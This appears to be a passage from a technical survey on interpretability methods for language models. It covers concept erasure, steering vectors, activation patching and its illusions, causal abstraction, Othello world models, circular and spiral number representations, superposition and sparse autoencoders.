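All three methods reduced a new probe's accuracy to roughly that of always guessing the most common tag. With iterative projection, the random control did more damage than the erasure, so that test couldn't show that BERT uses parts of speech. The other two tests show that it does, but LEACE's drop of 23 points is less than a third of the 80-point drop from iterative projection.

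*LEACE* also reports erasing linear information about parts of speech at every layer of larger language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random deletions left it at 0.69. An older method that removes the same information raised the loss to 3.24, so most of its increase was unnecessary damage.

Even LEACE probably does some unnecessary damage. Using it to erase part-of-speech information from Pythia-12B raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, while predicting each token by how common it is gives 2.66. Losing that information shouldn't make a model do worse than ignoring the context altogether, so some of the increase must come from activations that later layers can't handle properly.

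The mathematical guarantee also has a gap. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when the classes have equal averages, a linear score can still rank them better than chance. Suppose that along some direction one class is always at 0, while the other is at 1 for 90% of examples and at −9 for the rest. Both average 0, so a logistic probe trained on this direction would learn nothing. Yet ranking examples by their position gives an AUROC of 0.9.

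### Erasing parity

Jiang used iterative projection to repeat the tests in which deleting one direction had seemed harmless. The models included Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, both pretrained on text and then fine-tuned to track parity. The cost of an edit was

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

so 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing.

| Edit, parity task | Pythia-160M | Mamba-130M |
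| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the probe's direction, at the layer where the probe is best | 0.036 | 0.0002 |
| Erase by iterative projection, at the first readable layer | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Delete a random subspace of the same size as the erased one | 0.024 | 0.013 |

The edits were in the last three layers of Pythia and the last two of Mamba, where parity is the answer the model is about to give, so erasing it should do harm. The experiment therefore reveals little about how these models work, but it is a good test of the two methods because we know the right result in advance. Erasure showed that the models needed parity, while deleting one direction did not.

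The size of the effect is much less certain. The drops varied widely between the four fine-tuning runs of each model, with standard deviations of 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba. Across parity and bracket tracking, the probe fell to chance within the limit of 256 deleted directions in only 4 of 16 runs. On parity, new probes still scored 0.54 on Pythia and 0.64 on Mamba. Jiang therefore treats the drops as lower bounds. That would be right if all the damage came from losing parity, but the erasure deleted an average of 140 directions in Pythia and 255 in Mamba, which may have removed other information the models needed. LEACE would delete only one direction, so repeating the test with it would show whether the models still lose as much.

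The comparison with random subspaces is also less reassuring on other tasks. For bracket tracking in Pythia, erasure reduced performance by 0.92, but deleting 256 random directions, a third of the layer's dimensions, also reduced it by 0.42.

Erasure can also fail, as it did in one small Mamba model. Deleting 23 directions at the last of its four layers brought the parity probe down to 0.514, but the model lost no accuracy. Little more than the output layer came after that point, and the output layer could most likely still use some trace of parity that the linear probe missed. All of these models are small and fine-tuned on artificial tasks, so the results may not carry over to concepts like deception in a large model.

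### Erasing correlated features

A matched random subspace shows that the erased directions were special, but not that the model used them for the concept in question. Take again the activation that blends truth t and familiarity f:

h = a t u + b f v

Suppose that true and false statements are equally common, as are familiar and unfamiliar ones, and let ρ be the correlation between t and f. The average activation is then a u + ρ b v for true statements and the negative of that for false ones. Unless ρ is 0, any linear erasure that makes the two averages equal also affects familiarity. The remaining signal is proportional to f − ρt, the part of familiarity that truth can't predict. If ρ is close to 1, almost nothing remains, so a model that relies only on familiarity will fail as if it had relied on truth.

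Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this happens in practice. They proved that a probe may put weight on correlated features even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. They then trained *clean* classifiers only on examples where the concept had the same value, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never".

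Erasing the concept should not have harmed the clean classifiers. But whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data used for erasure, iterative projection eventually reduced the contradiction classifier's accuracy to chance. Anyone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial dataset, the first rounds of projection mixed concept and task features, which made a clean classifier depend more on the concept.

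Elazar and colleagues had tried to rule out such damage by giving BERT the correct label back and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered to only 20% for grammatical relations, which is good evidence that erasing them removed too much. It recovered completely for the 12 parts of speech, but this is weaker evidence that the erasure did no such damage, because knowing a word's part of speech helps to predict the word whether or not the original model used it.

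The clean classifier is a better control because it can't be using the concept, so we should discount whatever harm the same erasure does to it. A clean version of a large language model is hard to train, so the practical alternative is to cross the labels before looking for the directions, as in a good test of a probe. Then ρ is 0 and the class averages differ only along u, but correlated features that nobody has thought of remain a problem.

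### What to check, in order

A failure at any of these steps makes the later ones hard to interpret:

1. *Probe and edit the same activations.* In Mamba, each block returns its own output separately from the running total, and the total it returns is one block out of date. Jiang found that this stored total differed from the true one by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end. In Pythia, the last activation that standard software saves has already gone through a normalisation step. A probe trained on one version and an edit applied to the other don't test the same thing.

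2. *Refit the probe after the edit.* If the new probe still works, the property is still there. The same is true if its accuracy is far below chance. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* found that some erasures pushed refitted probes towards 0% and would have passed as successful. It recommends reporting whichever is larger, the accuracy or 1 minus the accuracy.

3. *Delete a random subspace of the same size.* The random directions should also carry about as much of the activations' variance as the erased ones. A probe's direction can carry very little. For parity in the pretrained Mamba, it carried no more than a random direction, so the drop of 0.0002 from deleting it meant nothing.

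4. *Measure the side effects.* Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, do this with separate probes, trained on data in which the properties are independent. In "the boy with the keys … the door", an edit that removes the number of "boy" should leave a probe for it undecided between singular and plural. The prediction for "keys" shouldn't change. They score both requirements from 0 to 1 and take the harmonic mean, so an edit that scores 0.9 on removal and 0.3 on side effects gets only 0.45.

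When Canby and colleagues applied these scores to BERT, no method was reliable at every layer. Iterative projection and a related method, which delete grammatical number, did far worse than edits that changed singular to plural or the reverse. They didn't test LEACE. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scores to compare edits in Llama 3 8B, so the side-effect check is feasible for larger models too.

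## Adding or swapping a direction to test whether it changes behaviour

Deleting a direction tests whether the model needs it. Researchers can also push an activation along the direction, or replace its value along that direction with the value from another input, and check whether the output changes as if the concept had changed. If it does, that is more informative than a drop in accuracy after deletion, because an edit is less likely to produce a specific new answer by accident than to cause mistakes. But the result shows only that the edit is sufficient for the effect, and such an edit can succeed along a direction that the model never uses.

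### Two ways to edit an activation

*Steering* adds the same vector to every activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength, with a negative α pushing the opposite way. *Patching* takes the new value from a second run of the model. If v has length 1, h is the activation for the original input and s the activation for the second input, the edit is

h′ = h + (v · s − v · h) v

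The patched activation h′ has the second input's value along v and the first input's values in all perpendicular directions. The patched value always comes from a real input, whereas a large α can push an activation far outside its normal range. But a patched activation can still combine values that never occur together.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network turns a number x into three hidden values and then into an output y:

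h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The network's output always equals its input x, which reaches the output only through h₃. Adding 2 to h₂ raises the output by 4, so steering along h₂ works. Yet h₂ is 0 for every input, so it can't represent x. A probe can read x perfectly from h₁, even though h₁ has no effect on the output.

Lee and colleagues accordingly list "a probe can measure the concept" and "adding a vector can change the concept" as separate hypotheses.

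### The Othello network

The strongest evidence that a model both stores and uses directions comes from a small network trained on the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs caught in a line between it and another disc of its own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without telling it the rules or that a board exists. Nonlinear probes recovered the board from the activations better than linear ones, and edits based on the nonlinear probes could change the predicted moves, so the model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

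Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the difficulty came from the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move:

| Method | Accuracy across the eight layers |
| --- | --- |
| Linear probe: black, white, empty | 62.2% to 75.0% |
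| Nonlinear probe: black, white, empty | 63.4% to 98.7% |
| Linear probe: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% to 99.6% |
| Guess each square's most common state at that point in the game | 61.8% |

The labels matter because a linear probe can only add. Let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour is then the product m·t, with +1 for black, so a linear probe can't compute it even if it can recover both m and t. It can still identify the empty squares. Over a whole game, a probe that identified every empty square and assigned disc colours at random would score about 73%, close to the black-and-white probe's score.

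Other studies support the linear account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard conclude that seven language models all learn the board layout when trained on Othello.

To test whether the model uses the board, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square at every layer. The model should then predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the model's top N predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. These are the average errors over 1,000 positions:

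| Change to the board | No edit | Edit using the nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Every illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means the model got every move right in at least about 95% of positions. The comparison doesn't include random directions, but adding one would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a board that differs by one disc. The score also reflects side effects, since damage to other squares would usually change which moves are legal.

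Linear probes can read the board from the model's activations when its squares are labelled "mine" and "yours", and editing that representation can control the model's moves. It is less clear whether the model always relies on it. From about the middle of the game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes recover the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has simpler shortcuts for nearly full boards. Yet in the second half of the game, the edits reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so an edit can control the output even when the model may have another way to reach the answer.

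The edits also worked only when applied to enough layers, perhaps because later layers can still draw on information from earlier ones.

### Steering language models is less reliable

Othello has exact rules, and every square has a known state. Behaviours such as flattery have neither, so researchers usually take the difference of means over pairs of examples with and without the behaviour:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

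Adding this vector is called contrastive activation addition. Researchers have reported useful directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal (a chat model's tendency to decline some requests).

The average effect of steering can hide failures. Suppose steering raises the log-odds of the desired answer by 3 on 70% of questions and lowers them by 2 on the other 30%. The average effect is still +1.5. According to Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that reliability depended heavily on the behaviour and the dataset, and that some behaviours couldn't be steered at all. On some inputs the effect was negligible or the opposite of what was intended. Vectors also transferred poorly when the prompts changed.

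Calculus shows how the same vector can help on one input and hurt on another. If f is the model's score for the desired answer, a small edit changes it by about

α v · ∇f(h)

where ∇f(h) is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest from h. If the rest of the network were linear, the gradient would be the same for every input. In a real network it varies, and wherever it makes an angle of more than 90° with v, steering lowers the score.

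Braun looked for ways to predict these failures in Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ had high cosine similarity to their average v, and when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along v. Researchers can check both conditions before steering the model.

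Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that the dataset mixes several concepts. If a dataset called "ambition" includes questions about money, status and power, its difference vectors will point different ways even if each of the three has a direction that represents it well.

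Braun also built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a successful steering vector is not necessarily the only direction for its concept.

Prompting is an important baseline for steering because it requires no access to the model's activations. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that used Google's Gemma 2 models, prompting beat every steering method tested, and fine-tuning came second. This is evidence against steering as a practical tool, but only weak evidence about how the model represents concepts. A prompt can influence every layer, and its effect can vary with the question, so steering could easily do worse even if its direction represents the concept.

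### Controls for a steering experiment

A steering experiment should compare v with many random directions of the same length, applied at the same layers and tokens, to test whether any push of that size would change the behaviour in the same way. As with deletion, random directions are a fairly weak control. A better one is to shuffle the labels "with" and "without" among the training examples, compute a new v and rescale it to the original length. That vector comes from the same activations but has no systematic connection to the behaviour. Experimenters can also add a direction for an unrelated concept to test whether any meaningful edit would have the same effect.

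Researchers should measure off-target effects separately. A vector for honesty that also makes answers shorter, ruder or less accurate may have changed the measured behaviour indirectly. Strong steering can degrade the text, so researchers should report the effect at several values of α and performance on unrelated tasks. They should also let the model write freely, because comparing only two chosen answers can miss a third that the model would give instead, as in the word-analogy tests.

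A study should report the effect on every example, or at least the share of examples on which the effect reverses. Researchers can also flip the sign of α as an easy extra check. If v encodes the strength of a concept, adding −αv should reduce the behaviour, whereas damage to the model would tend to look similar with either sign.

### How a patch can open a dormant pathway

Passing all these controls still doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. In the three-value network, take the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂:

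v = (1, 1, 0) / √2

Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1:

1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
2. Their values along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, a gap of 4/√2.
3. Adding (4/√2)v, which is (2, 2, 0), to the second activation gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Patching along v works perfectly, just as it would along h₃, the value the network uses. Patching along h₁ or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1, because h₁ is *disconnected*, meaning that it distinguishes the inputs without affecting the output, and h₂ is *dormant*, meaning that it can affect the output but never varies. Patching along v writes part of the difference in h₁ into h₂, which changes the output through a normally inactive pathway.

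Neither a probe nor deleting v would reveal the problem. A probe can read x perfectly from v. Deleting v leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), for which the output is always 0, as if the network had depended on v. But deleting h₁ and h₂ together leaves the output unchanged, which shows that the network needed neither.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. They patched between versions with the two names in opposite order, trying to make the model choose the wrong name. They looked for a direction using *distributed alignment search*, which trains v by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect.

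They searched in two places. One was the hidden layer of an MLP, a block that each transformer layer contains, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The other was the running total of activations after the same layer, known as the residual stream. In the table, 0% means that the patch didn't change the model's preference for the right name, and anything above 100% means that it reversed the preference on average:

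| What was patched | Shift in preference, MLP | Shift in preference, residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP's 3,072 hidden values feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the output. For the residual stream, "connected" means that three attention heads important for this task can read the direction. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part, but the MLP direction loses most of its effect. One direction in the MLP also seems to matter even though patching the whole MLP activation doesn't help, which is suspicious. There was a direction with a stronger effect even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers.

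The same effect can mislead studies of where a model stores facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but the answer no longer changed when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. They also showed that a popular way of editing facts, a small change to an MLP's weights, is nearly equivalent to editing along such a direction across a range of layers. Rewriting a fact in a layer therefore doesn't prove that the model stored it there.

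### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They point out that a direction the model uses can also have a disconnected part, because activations can extend into dimensions that later weights ignore. Even h₃ in the small network has one. The connected part of h₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5. h₃ would therefore fail the test, although it is the one direction that everybody accepts.

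The result depends on a detail. Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a vector of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the honest direction look even worse. In this network it does the opposite, and the output returns to 5. The suspect direction can be put through the same calculation:

| Direction | Output after the full patch | Connected part, original length | Connected part, rescaled to length 1 |
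| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₃, which the network uses | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Neither version distinguishes the genuine direction from the suspect one. The output is a single number, so only one direction is connected, and the connected part of any other direction lies along it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden values can swap the two directions' roles. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, which has up to 768 connected dimensions.

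Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. They note that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a shift of about 50% without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by half is important. Wu and colleagues object that, in the factual edits, each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may do no more than produce one particular answer.

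The objection about single facts is strong, but the name experiment was tested on new names, objects and sentence templates. Its most convincing evidence is that patching the whole MLP activation had no useful effect and that the method also worked with random weights. Neither result depends on the disputed test. We therefore can't conclude from the 46.7% shift that GPT-2 normally keeps the order of the names in this MLP. However, not every direction with a disconnected part is an illusion. It is sensible to patch the whole component as well, and to prefer the residual stream, because all information passing between layers at a given token has to go through it.

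### Flexible maps can fit almost any explanation

Researchers often use patching experiments to argue that a network implements a particular algorithm. *Causal abstraction* makes this claim precise. Researchers choose a variable in the algorithm and a matching part of the network's activation, then replace the value of each on one input with its value on another. If the network's output agrees with the algorithm's for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

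The matching part doesn't have to be a direction. A researcher can use an *alignment map* φ to convert the activation into new coordinates, swap some of them, and convert the result back with the inverse of φ. If φ is a rotation, this is ordinary patching along directions. With a nonlinear φ, researchers could find variables that the network stores nonlinearly.

However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. The network must also have enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

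If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

In practice, too, nonlinear maps can match an algorithm to a model that can't do the task. On the task of choosing between two names, they matched an algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. They also found good matches in small trained models that had never learned the task. A simpler network with random weights matched an algorithm for comparing pairs of inputs more than 80% of the time. But the match for a third algorithm, which stores a copy of the first input, stayed near 50%, probably because the maps weren't flexible enough.

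The theorem doesn't establish whether a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, the matches no longer held. Linear maps also followed the model's real ability much more closely than nonlinear maps did as it learned the task. Testing on new inputs and randomly initialised networks is therefore as important for causal experiments as for probes, where flexible classifiers created the same problem.

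### Linear maps can also connect unrelated directions

Restricting φ to linear maps rules out the most extreme cases but doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia-1b on the absurd rule that sentences about a man take a singular verb and sentences about a woman take a plural one. The model doesn't follow this rule, but a linear map made it look as if gender controlled the verb.

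An ordinary patch uses v both to measure the difference between two inputs and to edit the activation. A general linear map can use two different vectors, r for measuring and w for editing:

h′ = h + [r · (s − h)] w, with r · w = 1

Suppose the first coordinate is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the second is negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). Let r = (1, 0.5) and w = (0, 2). Swapping from "the woman" into "the man" gives

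(−1, −1) + 2 × (0, 2) = (−1, 3)

and the verb becomes plural. The map has used a difference in gender to push the activation along the direction for number. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever one direction separates the inputs and another controls the output, provided the groups are tight enough and far enough apart. The experiments took place in the residual stream, so choosing that location isn't a complete safeguard.

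The rule about gender is implausible, but the same problem affected a reasonable hypothesis about arithmetic. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a 1 from the units to the tens, and Llama 3.1 8B might do the same. A search using only rotations found no "carry" variable in the model. Adding a linear transformation of just two coordinates after the rotation made the swaps work, changing the model's answer from 91 to 81 as the hypothesis predicts.

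Sutter and colleagues then examined the two-dimensional plane they had found with the map. One direction separated sums that need a carry from those that don't, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. Deleting the whole plane lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1% on average. The model could therefore add almost as accurately without the plane, even though the plane could control its answer. Other parts of the model may have compensated for the deletion.

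## Concepts that are not stored as a single direction

Every test so far checks whether a candidate direction is the right one, but some concepts have no single right direction. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral, and linear probes can easily decode both. A model can also store a concept as a direction that no linear probe decodes reliably, because other concepts overlap with it. A probe's score therefore doesn't prove whether a concept is stored as a single direction.

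### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model spaces the days evenly around a circle, with Monday as day 0 and Sunday as day 6. Day k then has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

If the seven days of the week are represented as the corners of a heptagon, a linear probe can read both coordinates of each day with an R² of 1. A linear classifier with one output per day also identifies every day correctly, because a straight line can separate any corner from the rest. Both would get the same scores if the model represented each day as a separate direction.

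However, no single direction represents the day. The first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and the coordinate along any other direction in the plane also rises for part of the week and falls for the rest. A linear probe that predicts the day's number from 0 to 6 has an R² of only 0.66. The offset from one day to the next also varies. Going from Monday to Tuesday adds (−0.38, 0.78), while Thursday to Friday adds (0, −0.87), and the cosine between these offsets is −0.90. The step is a rotation, so a linear relational map fits it exactly.

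Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles for days of the week and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for twentieth-century years in GPT-2. They found them by grouping similar entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. They call a feature with several dimensions *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude might vary independently, and would then count as two features. The coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

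They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the word "Monday", they moved the two circle coordinates to another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. Two coordinates are therefore enough to set the starting day. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems and 10 of the 144 month problems, so the evidence for its circles is purely geometric.

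### What lies between two days

Engels and colleagues also noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Adding a clock time to a day moved the day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as adding clock times did.

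In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally strong push outside the circle's plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. Time of day seems to have its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the circle.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is made up of seven separate states. When they steered the model around the circle in an early layer, its output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. This evidence is less clear-cut because much of the pattern comes from the model's predictions of the day names. Weekdays are also discrete, so a continuous concept like colour might behave differently. Even if the weekdays are seven separate states, they are arranged in a circle and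 so are not stored as a single direction.

### Numbers on a spiral

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 as a line combined with several circles:

h(a) ≈ C · [a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here a is the number and C is a fitted matrix. The circle with T = 10 tracks the last digit, and the part with T = 2 tracks whether the number is even. Because the representation also contains the line, a linear probe can predict the number's size well without revealing any of the circles.

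Researchers tested the spiral by patching activations in GPT-J. They inserted the fitted spiral's value for one number into a sum that began with a different number, then measured how much the score rose for the answer that the inserted number would give. It rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the whole activation, 6.1 for nine principal components and 3.1 for a polynomial. A spiral fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. On three other tasks, including integer division, the spiral did worse than the principal components, so it probably isn't the whole representation.

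Similar number circles help answer calendar questions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they patched from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they patched from questions about months into addition problems, it gave the expected sum, or oddly that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never answered with a month. At the last token, the model does the addition in layer 18, but the circle for the answer appears only around layers 22 to 25.

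The experiments by Engels and colleagues show that the weekday circle can supply the starting day, but not that the model finds the answer by moving around the circle.

### A curve that a linear probe reads almost perfectly

To break lines correctly in fixed-width text, a model has to track how many characters are already on the line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026; first published October 2025) studied this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance.

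A curve shaped like a spring shows how both can be true. If the activation for count t is

(ct, cos t, sin t)

then a probe can read t perfectly from the first coordinate, even if c is tiny and nearly all the variance is in the other two. Steering along the first coordinate alone would push the activation off the spring, to a point that doesn't correspond to any count.

Gurnee and colleagues changed where the model broke the line by replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count in only the six dimensions. Deleting those dimensions hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break.

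The paper also explains why storing counts along a curve is useful. If counts were evenly spaced on a straight line starting at zero, 150 would be 150 times as far from zero as 1 is, whereas points on a curve can all be at a similar distance from zero. A linear map can also rotate a curve, which lets the model align the current count with the width of earlier lines. If the count and the width were each stored as a single number, a linear map could only rescale or shift them.

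A shape that fits a model's activations may do so only over a limited range. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a helix fitted a base model's activations with an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 for counts up to 300.

### Storing order by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found an encoding that, unlike circles and spirals, isn't confined to a small subspace. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single running activation, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens.

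The smallest networks store every token along the same direction regardless of its position, and use the size of the vector to mark the position. Decimal digits work in a similar way. The sequence 3, 1, 4 becomes

3 + 0.1 + 0.04 = 3.14

When the network repeats a sequence, it removes each token as it outputs it. Similarly, you have to subtract the 3 from 3.14 to isolate the second digit, because no weighted sum of the number gives that digit. In networks with 64 hidden units, linear and ordinary nonlinear probes failed to read the whole sequence at once, but a probe that removed one token at a time succeeded.

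The researchers compared edits that should replace a token if the network used a particular encoding:

| Encoding assumed by the edit | Success, 64 units | Success, 128 units | Success, 1,024 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| A separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 54% | 100% |
| Position marked by size | 87% | 89% | 94% |

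The last edit also works in the largest networks, which have separate subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show which encoding a network uses. The evidence for storage by magnitude comes from the smallest networks, where the linear edits fail. These networks are tiny and learned one artificial task, and Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers.

### How a linear probe can fail on a linear encoding

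A layer with *d* dimensions can hold only *d* perpendicular directions. In *superposition*, a model represents more than *d* features by letting their directions overlap. This works reasonably well if only a few features are active at once. The activation is still a sum of directions, as the linear representation hypothesis requires, but reading individual features from it can be difficult.

Take three features in two dimensions, with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0.6, −0.8), and suppose that at most two are present at a time:

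| Features present | Activation | Is A present? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0, 0) | No |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | No |
| C | (0.6, −0.8) | No |
| A | (1, 0) | Yes |
| A and B | (1.6, 0.8) | Yes |
| A and C | (1.6, −0.8) | Yes |
| B and C | (1.2, 0) | No |

If the training data include every case except B and C together, a probe can detect A perfectly by checking whether the first coordinate is above 0.8. When B and C do appear together, that coordinate is 1.2, so the probe wrongly reports A. Retraining a linear probe on all seven cases can't fix this, because the activation for A alone lies on the straight line between the activations for "none" and "B and C", and no linear cut can separate it from both. All seven activations are different, though, so a nonlinear method given the three directions can work out which features are present.

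Deletion also fails here. When B and C are both active, removing direction A leaves an activation of (0, 0), as if neither were there. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) also warns that under superposition, researchers can't simply remove a direction even when they know it belongs to a feature.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that are linearly *represented* from those that are linearly *accessible*. In its example, there are a million features, with 100 active at once. Nonlinear methods would need about 920 dimensions to recover them and linear methods about 20,000, while a typical model has 4,096. These figures omit unknown constant factors, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

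In simulations, the researchers withheld some combinations of features from training. With up to 500 features, linear probes got 83% of cases right on the new combinations. A classifier trained on features recovered by *sparse coding*, which searches for a small set of active features separately for each activation, got 92%. A classifier given the true directions got about 97%. All the classifiers were trained on the same limited combinations, so misleading correlations in the training data can't fully explain the probe's errors. Nobody has run this test on a real language model, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

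### Sparse autoencoders as evidence

A sparse autoencoder assumes that each activation is a weighted sum of directions, so it returns a list of directions whatever the shape of the representation. That list is therefore not by itself evidence that models represent concepts linearly, though researchers often cite it as such. With enough dictionary entries, an autoencoder can approximate a curve by short segments. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten entries covered the character-count curve, each active over its own range. Someone examining them one at a time could easily have mistaken them for ten separate features.

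The entries' readable meanings are not strong evidence either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each entry from examples, then used its description to judge which marked tokens activated the entry. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUROC scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. The scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, which destroyed the word's identity.

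However, the autoencoders found different kinds of entries in random and trained networks. Entries in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while entries in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens. A researcher who wants to show that an entry reflects learning should therefore check whether it captures more than particular words.

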